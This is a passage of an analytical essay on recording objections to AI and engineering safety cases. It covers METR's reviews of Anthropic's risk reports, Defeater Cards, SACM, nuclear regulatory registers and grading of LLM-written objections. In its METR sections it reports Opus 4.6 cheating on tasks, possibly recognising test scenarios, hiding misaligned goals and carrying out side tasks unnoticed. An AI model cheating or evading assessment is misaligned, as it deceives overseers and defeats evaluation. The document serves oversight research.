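The differences between the drafts match METR's own list of two significant issues, six minor ones and one privately resolved issue removed. Readers can tell how many issues were new, which they had to guess for the pilot report.

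METR removed two significant issues. In one, it had objected that Anthropic concentrated on reinforcement learning as a source of misaligned goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. In the other, it had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which capabilities sabotage would require, ideally in a testable form. Two of the minor issues concerned statements that Anthropic had made without explaining its reasoning.

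METR's list still shows only METR's side of the exchange. If METR objected that a statement had no reason given for it and later withdrew the objection, Anthropic may have added a reason or deleted the statement. A reader has to compare the two versions of Anthropic's report to find out which.

The removals also had little effect on the ratings. METR changed its rating for only one of 15 claims, that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR mostly agreed with this claim in February and fully agreed in March.

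METR kept some objections but weakened them. In February it wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. It also wanted Anthropic to support its view of the differences with experiments. In March METR called the differences only "plausibly" large enough and dropped the request for experiments. METR counted this as one minor issue in both versions.

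METR kept its two main disagreements. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and because the assessment had missed mild misbehaviour that METR knew about. For example, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not tested or checked the two models in the same way. METR argued that if the assessment missed these behaviours, it might also have missed worse ones. METR was also "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment.

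The other main disagreement was about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR did not think such a small survey would reliably detect a dangerous new capability.

### Answers that only METR saw

METR's Opus 4.6 reviews use the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for objections that Anthropic answered privately without changing its report. For one test, Anthropic had written only that the result meant little because the model's full ability had not been drawn out. METR wanted to know the score. Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low, and METR marked the issue as resolved. After Anthropic added information to the March version of its report, METR removed the issue.

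For the two issues that kept the label in March, readers can see what METR asked and that it was satisfied, but Anthropic's answers are not in the risk report. METR summarized one answer, which was that the model generally does reason in writing about its decisions to cheat on a particular test. For the other, METR said only that Anthropic had explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did.

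Private answers from Anthropic could also lead METR to lower an issue's grade. Anthropic had used a model to scan its reinforcement-learning tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR originally considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then sent more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those tasks. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

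METR was concerned about how well Opus 4.6 had done on a test of carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic replied that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the result but made it slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The second concern applies to the whole report, but METR mentions it only in a comment on a minor issue.

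METR applied its four redaction criteria to the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the report. It found the redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers it gave in private, which had led METR to drop or downgrade several objections.

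METR (2026) recommends the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. That review is useful for judging how well Anthropic argued without help, but the March review is the better guide to the revised argument.

### Removing an objection before the reply

METR next reviewed one section of a separate document, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The section covered the danger that AI could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D in key fields, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for the rest. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees.

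This time METR had access to the survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as those who put it at 45%. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic also told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage reassuring answers. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

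METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation is not enough to show that the risk is low, and this would apply even if the survey were perfect. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, R&D would not be fully automated. AI progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers.

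Of the 16 employees, three at first thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Both of METR's reviews of the sabotage report state that all five changed their answers. During the R&D review, however, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. The correction appears in the R&D review but not in the sabotage reviews.

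METR treated this miscount as a significant issue. It also raised as a minor issue that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's software, but the report left out the word "modest". On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic both its original review, which contained the two issues, and an updated one without them. METR had removed them because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

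METR had withdrawn two objections because it expected Anthropic to make corrections, but at that point Anthropic had not yet made them. The practical risk was small, since both corrections were easy and METR promised a further update if the public report differed in any way that materially affected its opinion. But withdrawing the objections changed METR's overall verdict on the evidence. The original review reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the updated review reports none. METR (2026) again directs readers to the original.

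The updated review still lists four significant and three minor issues, including the objection about acceleration without full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

### Accepting a conclusion without its argument

This is consistent, because METR's main objections were undercutting ones. If a reviewer rejects the company's tests of model M but knows from her own tests that M can't write a working exploit, she can reject the argument for C0 and still believe C0. The company has not met its burden of proof, so her belief has to rest on her own evidence.

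METR based its conclusion about the pilot report mostly on Anthropic's argument. It thought some of the evidence was weaker than Anthropic did, but that the rest was enough to support the conclusion for Opus 4. For Opus 4.1, METR also relied on redacted information. In the review of Opus 4.6, METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability emerging. In the R&D review, METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research.

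The lack of reported incidents in public use supports METR's conclusion about automated research more strongly than its conclusion about sabotage, because sabotage is more likely to go unnoticed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reviewer still thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research, and is 90% sure that somebody would have reported it by now if it could. When no report appears, her estimate falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is secretly sabotaging its users' work, but only a 30% chance that anyone would have noticed, the lack of reports lowers that estimate only to about 7%. It is evidence against sabotage mainly because it suggests that the model's abilities are limited.

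Evidence from public use also comes too late to justify releasing a model. METR could use it in April because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. A reviewer of an unreleased model has to rely on the developer's argument and private tests.

METR's severity grades don't show how much it relied on its own evidence. METR defines a significant issue as one that doesn't affect the key conclusion, and it gave that grade to serious faults in the R&D argument because other evidence supported the conclusion. METR wrote that without that evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. The same fault can therefore be graded significant or critical depending on what else the reviewer knows.

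METR could avoid this ambiguity by giving each issue two grades, one for the damage to the developer's argument and one for the effect on METR's own opinion of the risk. The objection about acceleration would then get a high grade for the first and a low one for the second. METR's ratings table records significant issues with Anthropic's reasoning beside its agreement with the conclusion, but a reader has to read the text to learn that METR would probably have disagreed without evidence from elsewhere.

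### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more detailed argument about misalignment. The argument is still in prose, but it has eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is in effect a side-claim that Anthropic has considered all the important dangers.

The numbering makes it easier to question how the evidence combines. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Its four sub-claims are weaker. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and an analysis of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four separate reasons can together justify more confidence than any one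 of them, but these reasons would overlap if a model were good at hiding misalignment, because earlier models might have hidden it too.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic redacted nothing, but Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to its feedback, mostly to wording but also to some of their methodology. They did not change their conclusions.

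As in the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It has since agreed to different terms for later work. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic may request redactions only in defined categories.

METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research. It reviewed a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and published its findings on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only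 if it comes before the risk is high.

In the spring, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. By November this was the main subject of the dispute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that AI itself had caused much of the increase. It also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took her colleagues' findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her reading goes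 further than the review, which called such acceleration plausible for the July models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR had said of the pilot report that almost none of the redactions were material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see where evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

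## What the records of objections hold

METR's reviews often show that an objection disappeared between drafts, but seldom what made it disappear. To preserve that information, someone has to keep a record of each objection from the day a reviewer raises it. In the invented case, D1 is the objection that weak testing software kept model M from seeing the results of its commands. It goes through five stages:

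- Raised: the reviewer writes the objection down and names the step it concerns, from the 60 failed attempts (E1) to the claim that M succeeds on under 10% of attempts (C1).
- Assigned: a member of the safety team agrees to reply by a certain date.
- Answered: the team submits R1, its rerun with better software.
- Closed: someone with the authority to do so decides that R1 is good enough.
- Reopened: the reviewer finds that R1 used an earlier version of the model (D2), so the reason for closing D1 no longer holds.

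An objection can also become a residual doubt, which is different from closing it because the objection still stands.

The record should have separate entries for answering an objection and closing it, since a poor reply can leave the objection unresolved. It should also give the reason for closing, because the team could close D3 (the objection that two capable experts scored under 10% on the proxy tasks) either by adding evidence or by narrowing C0.

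The reason also matters when new information arrives. D2 reopens D1 only because the team relied on R1 to close D1. If the record contained only a closing date, someone who discovered the mistake about versions might not realise that it affected D1.

### Sixteen criteria from 46 papers

In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed the Defeater Card, a form for recording a single objection, which they derived from their survey of 46 papers. They modelled it partly on Model Cards and Data Cards, the standard summaries that some developers publish with AI models and datasets.

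To find the papers, they searched four databases and followed the citations of important works. Two team members sorted the material into themes independently and then settled their differences. The team combined the themes with its own experience of writing safety cases to produce 16 criteria:

| Theme | Number of criteria | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 3 | How someone found the objection, what prompted it, and the version and stage of development |
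| Auditability | 2 | The contributors' expertise and a trail of what they contributed |
| Justification and scope | 5 | Reasons, assumptions, severity and likelihood, operating conditions, affected component |
| Mitigation | 4 | The remedy and its limits, triggers for re-evaluation, remaining risk, and how reliable the remedy is |
| Dialectic reasoning | 2 | The thread of challenges and replies, and the decisions made in each round |

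The criteria are therefore based on researchers' recommendations and the team's judgement rather than on evidence that the practices improve reviews. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the literature is small and that their analysis is partly subjective.

Besides its questions about what, why, who, when, where and how, the card has a metadata block at the top and space for comments at the bottom. The metadata block contains an identifier, tag, type, version, date and status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

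### Two completed cards

The first case study concerns a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. Its safety case contains the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other airborne hazards. The drone combines signals from radar, cameras and the radio broadcasts of other aircraft, and the argument depends on several sensors being more reliable than one. The objection is that badly calibrated sensors can make the combined result worse. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it.

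The completed card has much more detail than a red box in a diagram could. It records that the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions and that the objection is still open. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this isn't possible on every drone model, and some risk of missing an aircraft would remain.

The second case study covers a set of DNA strands that compute by reacting with one another. This technique could one day control where in the body a drug is released. The claim is that the strands reliably register the order in which inputs arrive. In laboratory experiments, the timing drifted. The researchers adjusted the strands and the concentrations, repeated the test, and found timings within 5% of the prediction. The card's status is "mitigated", with a note that temperature and ageing chemicals could still cause errors.

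These cards put the cause and the remedy side by side, so a reviewer can see where the record is weak and ask about it. The drone card attributes the fault to blocked views and radar clutter, but its remedy of keeping the camera away from the sun would do nothing about radar clutter. The DNA card reports that the problem occurred consistently when one part of the strands was six or seven units long, yet the remedy was to make that part five to seven units long, a range that includes both of those lengths. The change in concentrations may explain why the remedy worked, but the card gives no explanation.

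The drone card also has a labelling error. The claim under attack is labelled C3.2 on the card but G1.2 in the accompanying text, and the wording differs slightly. The label connects the card to the diagram, so a reader following it could look for the objection in the wrong place.

Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards from seven systems. They found that reviewers could understand the cards people wrote. They have not yet carried out a user study. Such a study could give two groups of reviewers the same case and objections, one group with cards and the other with ordinary notes, and plant a reply that used the wrong version of the system. If more reviewers with cards noticed the mistake, that would be evidence for the format.

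### A card for D1

Here is how the company might fill in the card for D1 after the reviewer raises D2. The dates and build numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier: D1. Tag: testing software. Type: evidence-based. Card version: 3. Date: 3 March. Status: open |
| What | Affected part: the step from E1 to C1. Description: the program that passed M's commands to the test machine cut off long results. Source: test logs |
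| Why | Reason: a capable model might also fail 60 times if it could not see its results. Assumption: M needed the missing text to choose its next command. Severity: high, because C1 had no other evidence |
| Who | An outside reviewer with experience of security testing; no automated tools |
| When | Trigger: any command with a long result. Frequency: all 60 attempts. Stage: testing before deployment |
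| Where | Component: testing software. Context: proxy tasks P, build 14 of M, tools T |
| How | Remedy: R1, a rerun with better software, with one success in 60 and an upper bound of 7.7%. Reliability: R1 used build 12, so it does not establish C1 for build 14 (see D2). Limitations: the bound assumes independent attempts. Remaining risk: not yet assessed |
| Comments | 3 March: reviewer raises D1. 14 March: team submits R1. 17 March: head of testing closes D1 because the bound is under 10%. 24 March: reviewer raises D2 and head of testing reopens D1. To close D1: a rerun on build 14 with a bound under 10% |

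The "Comments" entry is the most useful to a later reader because it contains the whole history of the dispute. The card has no separate fields for who closed an objection, who reopened it or what would answer it. Two of the 16 criteria require a thread of replies and a record of decisions, but on the card both end up partly in this free-text box. Neither published case study includes such a thread. The DNA card is version 3.0, but it doesn't explain what changed after versions 1 and 2.

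The version field can also mislead, because it holds the version of the card, while the version of M has to go under "Context". D2 depends entirely on the version of M, so if a team left out the build number, the card would look complete and nobody could spot the mistake from it. The "type" field doesn't separate rebutting from undercutting objections, although a reader can tell that D1 is undercutting from the reason given for it.

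When the team reruns the tests on build 14 (R2), it can change D1's status to "mitigated". D2 would presumably have its own card, and its status is harder to choose because D2 is still correct but no longer affects C1. "Open" would alarm readers needlessly, and readers could take "mitigated" to mean that the team had repaired R1. The team would need another status, such as "correct but no longer relevant".

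### What the exchange format can store

People can read a card, but a program can't easily use it to update a diagram. If the company and its reviewer use different software, they also need a file format that both programs can read. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), from the software standards body Object Management Group (OMG), provides one. Authors can use it for arguments drawn in either GSN or CAE.

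Every claim in an SACM file has a status. The default is "asserted". An author can change it to one of several others:

- "needsSupport", for a claim that still requires evidence or argument;
- "axiomatic", for a claim the author declares to be true without further support;
- "defeated", for a claim that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated;
- "asCited", for a claim that refers to another claim and rests on it.

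An author records an objection as a relationship between two elements. In an example from OMG, the author connects evidence E3 to claim G9 as counter-evidence, and then declares G9 defeated in a separate entry. A claim could therefore have counter-evidence attached and still be "asserted", which is a reasonable way to show that the dispute is unresolved.

In the case for M, the reviewer could attach the experts' scores (D3) to C2 as counter-evidence. If the team agreed that the scores refuted C2, it would mark C2 "defeated". D1 only undercuts the support for C1, so "needsSupport" would be more accurate for C1. The two values fit the difference between rebutting and undercutting objections quite well, provided that authors choose between them carefully.

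SACM is weaker at recording history because the status belongs to the claim, and a claim has only one status at a time. Suppose the team marks C1 "needsSupport" because of D1, changes it back to "asserted" after R1, and returns it to "needsSupport" after D2. The latest file would show the same status as before R1, and a reader would need the earlier files to learn that the team had once considered D1 resolved.

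None of the values above means that someone has accepted a residual doubt, or that the team has replied and is waiting for a decision. They also don't indicate how serious an objection is or who made the decision. The company could put all this in free-text notes, but the reviewer's software couldn't interpret them. SACM therefore works well for exchanging the current state of an argument, but the company would still have to keep the history of each objection elsewhere. The values come from version 2.3, and OMG lists a test version of 2.4 dated September 2026.

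### Queries, observations and issues

Britain's nuclear regulator keeps that history in a register outside the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses new reactor designs through Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary process that usually takes place before anyone applies to build on a particular site. The Environment Agency examines the same design for its effects on the environment. Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the two regulators sort their questions into three tiers:

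- A regulatory query is a request for clarification or more information, and doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.
- A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that the company has to do new work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

If the company answers a query badly, the regulators can turn the query into an observation or an issue. They can also raise either one directly when the problem is obvious. For every observation and issue, the company must submit a resolution plan that sets out the work it will do, how long this will take and which documents it will have to update. The plan isn't binding, because the company may later find a better way to reach an acceptable result.

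ONR publishes its observations, issues and assessment reports after removing commercial and security information. In an earlier edition of its guidance, ONR also promised to publish the resolution plans and to confirm when the company had resolved each matter. A company that disagrees with a decision can take its complaint up to the chief nuclear inspector. It can then request a formal review, but only of the process ONR used to reach the decision.

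The public part of the register is simple. ONR's *UK HPR1000 regulatory observations and resolution plans* is a table of 60 observations about one reactor design, with links to each observation, its plan and the letter closing it, so a missing letter is easy to notice. In November 2024, ONR's *Regulatory observations and resolution plans* had entries for the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor with a plan but no closure letter.

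A closure letter doesn't always mean that the company has solved the problem. In ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2015), the regulator closed an observation about Hitachi-GE's analysis of accident probabilities because it had escalated the observation to an issue, which is a more serious objection. Counting closure letters would wrongly treat this escalation as progress.

The plan also lets outsiders see delays. Hitachi-GE expected ONR to close that issue by 1 October 2016, according to its *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0002*. World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* reported on 6 April 2017 that ONR had closed it, about six months later than planned.

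### One issue from opening to closure

ONR's *UK ABWR regulatory issues and resolution plans* lists only two issues that ONR raised about Hitachi-GE's design, the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The other concerned the "source term", a description of the radioactive substances in the plant that could expose people to radiation or leave the plant as waste. Many other parts of the safety case, such as those on protecting workers and dismantling the plant, depend on this description, so an error in it could make them wrong too.

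The regulators first raised the matter as an observation in April 2014. ONR's *Source Terms* (2015), a later revision of that observation, contains nine numbered actions for Hitachi-GE. The first is to define the source terms, and the second is to show that they are adequate. For most actions, the document lists what the regulators expect in the answer. For example, Hitachi-GE had to show that its different sources of data were independent of one another. The company therefore knew beforehand what would satisfy the regulators, as the team did when the reviewer of M asked for a rerun "on M".

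Hitachi-GE replied with two reports in January 2015. The regulators discussed them with the company at meetings, sent written comments in March and gave more advice until April. They were still not satisfied, and on 2 June they escalated the first two actions to an issue.

ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015) lists seven reasons the reply failed. Hitachi-GE had calculated the source terms from assumptions it hadn't justified, some of which seemed to affect the results a great deal. It had defined an "average" source term that didn't cover every kind of operation the regulators had asked about. It had given no evidence for how much radioactive material would stick to surfaces inside the plant. These are mostly undercutting objections or complaints about gaps. The regulators did not claim to know that the plant would contain more radioactivity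 than Hitachi-GE had calculated.

When the objection was escalated, the regulators stated that their expectations were the same as in the original observation. The consequence was more serious, however, because an unresolved issue could now stop the design from being acceptable. Hitachi-GE had until 15 June to agree a new resolution plan, and could propose its own date for completing the work.

The company then rebuilt its argument around measurements from operating reactors, and used other methods where there were no suitable measurements. It revised its reports several times in response to further queries so, as in D2, an assessment of one version might not apply to the next. The ONR inspector therefore assessed a particular revision of each report, then sampled the latest revision to check that it contained the necessary changes.

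ONR's *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0001* (2016), dated 25 November, recommends closing the issue. Its 74 pages explain what the inspector examined, which standards applied and why the new evidence was good enough. It also states that closing the issue does not mean every question about the source terms is "completely resolved". The inspector expected further small changes as engineers used the figures elsewhere in the safety case.

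The inspector recorded the remaining questions as numbered "residual matters". One was whether other parts of the safety case used the source terms correctly. Another was whether the next edition of the main safety report, due in March 2017, would include them. These matters differ from residual doubts in Assurance 2.0 because nobody had accepted a risk. They were unfinished work, which ONR passed to other inspectors to act on "as considered appropriate". The numbering makes such matters easier to trace, but the instruction sets no deadline and leaves much to each inspector's judgment.

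The original observation stayed open because its other actions concerned different questions, such as whether the company had kept radioactivity as low as reasonably practicable. ONR closed it on 3 April 2017. According to ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2017), two questions remained, about cobalt-based alloys and the treatment of metal surfaces. ONR moved them to another observation, RO-ABWR-0035, because they were much narrower and concerned only the choice of materials.

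A member of the public can follow this objection through almost three years of records, but has to read an observation, an issue, an assessment and a letter, then a different observation for the last two questions. The issue lists the technical subjects it affects and the exact revisions of the reports it criticises, but not the numbered claims in the safety case, so a reader cannot go directly from the case to the objection.

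### Five formats compared

The table compares this register with the Defeater Card and the formats from earlier sections. The numbered list is from the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

| | GSN diagram | Numbered list | METR review | Defeater Card | Nuclear register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised it | No symbol for this | The review team, with a mark on points DeepMind had already noted | METR | Contributors' expertise, but not their names | ONR, sometimes with the Environment Agency |
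| Against which version | Clear only if the authors keep dated copies | One published case | A dated version of Anthropic's report | Stage of development; no separate field for the system's version | Titles and revision numbers of reports |
| Severity | No symbol for this | Strongest criticisms developed as counter-cases | Minor, significant or critical | Severity, impact and likelihood | Query, observation or issue |
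| Reply | Counter-argument or evidence attached to the challenge | Suggested repairs, but no reply from DeepMind | Sometimes a summary; some replies are private | Remedy and its limits | Resolution plan and references to the company's reports |
| Who closed it and why | A cross if the challenge succeeded, but no name | No closures | METR, with reasons in some cases | Status and reasons, but no field for who decided | ONR, with reasons in a letter or assessment |
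| Dissent | Unresolved challenges remain visible | No individual opinions | METR's disagreements with Anthropic | Disagreements among reviewers or with the team | A separate appeal by the company |
| What would reopen it | No symbol for this | No entry | Occasionally, a promise to update the review | Triggers for re-evaluation | No field on the form, but sometimes in the assessment |

The nuclear register has the best record of how an objection ended, partly because ONR had power over the company it was reviewing. Hitachi-GE needed ONR to accept its design, so it had to submit a plan and keep answering until ONR was satisfied. METR can ask Anthropic for a reply but can't withhold permission to release a model. If an AI developer copied ONR's forms without giving its reviewers any of ONR's authority, it might leave their objections unanswered.

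The card is better than the register at recording disagreement within a review. Once ONR has reached a decision, its register contains the official reasons but has no obvious place for an inspector's disagreement. On a card, the company could note that one reviewer of M considered R2 sufficient while another wanted different prompts. A later reader would then know which part of the decision was controversial.

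The conditions for reopening an objection matter more for AI than for a reactor, because a model may change every few weeks. ONR has companies freeze their reactor design on an agreed date and use a controlled process for later changes, so an objection and its reply normally concern the same plant. For D1, the company could write that any new build of M, or any change to the testing software, reopens the objection unless someone explains why R2 still applies. That rule would have caught the mistake in R1 without relying on the reviewer to notice it.

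### The cost of a fuller record

The Defeater Card has 24 fields, so the 20 objections in the review of DeepMind's case would need 480 entries. If each card took an hour to write, 20 cards would take about two and a half working days, or roughly 3% of the time the reviewers spent. Updating the cards whenever the case changes would take more work than writing them, and a case that covers a whole system may have far more objections. Gohar and colleagues accept that complete records take a lot of time and money. They suggest that software could fill in most of the metadata, and recommend starting with systems that one team develops and another maintains, since the second team wasn't there for the original discussion.

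ONR's tiers offer another way to save effort. A query needs only an answer, while an observation or issue also needs a plan and a public record. In the review of M, asking whether M had tools T during the tests could be a query. D1 would be an observation, because the team had to do new work. D3 would be an issue, because C0 can't be accepted while C2 is in doubt. Only D1 and D3 would then need a full card. But someone has to choose the tier early, when a serious objection may look like a request for clarification. ONR reduces the risk of a wrong choice by allowing escalation, and its assessment of the source terms also lists the queries its inspector raised.

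Putting everything in the diagram would avoid the need for a separate register, but the diagram would soon be hard to read. The case for M has five main elements, C0, C1, C2, E1 and E2. Adding D1, R1, D2, R2 and D3 would double that number, and the diagram would also need more arrows and a record of who said what. Gohar and colleagues note that others have extended diagrams to hold such detail, and that the result quickly becomes unwieldy. This matters for safety, because a reviewer who can't follow the main argument is less likely to find what is wrong with it.

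If the company moves the objections out of the diagram, a manager who sees a tidy box for C1 may assume that nobody has questioned it. The company could mark C1 with the number and current status of each objection, and keep the cards and replies in a register under the same numbers. The software would have to update the mark whenever the register changed. Otherwise, C1 could still appear settled in the diagram a week after D2 had reopened D1.

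## Language models that write and judge objections

The company's register can hold only the objections that somebody has thought of, and experienced engineers need a lot of time to think of them. In 2023 *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed asking a language model for doubts that engineers had missed. Researchers have since tested versions of the same procedure:

1. An engineer gives the model a fragment of the case and some background on the system.
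2. The model returns candidate objections.
3. People, or another program, grade the candidates.
4. The team adds the ones it accepts to the case or the register.

The material an engineer supplies limits which objections the model can find. In the case for M, a language model given only C1 and E1 might generate a question about whether the 60 attempts were independent. It could not find D1 without the test logs, or D2 without the build numbers. It could suggest giving the proxy tasks to human experts, but somebody would have to run that test to get the scores in D3. This limit is common in practice. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports that most approaches to generating cases rely on what the model learned in training rather than on documents about the product.

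### 171 objections to two industrial cases

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 171 objections to nine fragments of two industrial assurance cases. One case, with 317 elements, concerned a car's adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506 elements, concerned the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, which gave the model background information, generic doubts or challenges specific to the context.

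Each objection had to state what the flaw was, where in the case it was and why it mattered. Reviewers graded each part 0 if it was missing or did not meet the requirement, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One objection to the cruise control case was that nobody could be certain that its radar and machine-learning system would keep a safe distance. It got 1 for the flaw, which was generic, and 0 for the location, because it named no claim. It got 2 for the reason, which was that nobody can predict how a system will fail without analysing its internal workings.

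*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a set of slides about the study, reports that about 52% of the objections were concrete in all three parts and only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. But the developers of the two cases confirmed only 25% of the objections as reasonable doubts or errors. That is about 43 objections, while about 89 were concrete in all three parts. Even if all 43 were among those 89, the developers confirmed fewer than half of them.

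The 25% is also an imperfect measure of quality. The developers were judging objections to their own work, so they may have rejected some good ones. They may also have known of evidence that the model was not given.

In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the tool's objections to their cases. Viger reports that people alone found about 23% of the objections and the model alone found about 30%. This suggests that people and the model complement each other, though eight participants are too few for the exact figures to be very reliable. The practitioners found the tool most useful as a check after making a first pass themselves.

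### How far the graders agreed

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the grades from two of the reviewers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

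| Part of the objection | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two reviewers gave the same grade to 42 of the 75 reasons in the cruise control objections. Because both gave most of the reasons the top grade, they would have agreed on about 43 if they had assigned the same numbers of each grade at random.

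Disagreement between the graders matters most when it concerns the reason for an objection. An author can look up which claim an objection concerns, but has to understand the reason to know what would answer it. The 52% figure for fully concrete objections therefore depends a good deal on who graded them.

### A program that grades the objections

Rohlinger and colleagues then tried to automate the grading of the flaws and reasons. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4, to turn each objection into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict a grade from these numbers. Some versions also measured how similar the objection was to the claim it named and to the chain of claims above that claim.

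The researchers trained the classifiers mainly on objections that the two reviewers had graded alike, and tested them on 92 that the reviewers had graded differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. For each grade, F1 combines how often a classifier is right when it assigns that grade with the share of objections deserving the grade that it finds.

That score is much less impressive than it looks, because it apparently counts a match with either reviewer. If one reviewer gave a reason 1 and the other gave it 2, the program could hardly be wrong. The published totals and kappas imply that always giving the top grade would have matched at least one reviewer on between 83% and 96% of the items, depending on the case and the part of the objection. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues considered best overall came close to doing this, giving the top grade to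 about 92% of the items, and it did no better, matching on between 79% and 92%.

Its kappa with individual reviewers ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. Rohlinger and colleagues call this about 40% better than the agreement between the humans, but they had chosen test items on which the humans disagreed, so almost any grader would have looked better.

A more consistent grader also might not be more accurate. When two reviewers disagree about whether a reason is strong, one of them may know something about the system that the other doesn't, and the classifier can't detect this because it only compares texts.

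### Models as reviewers of GSN cases

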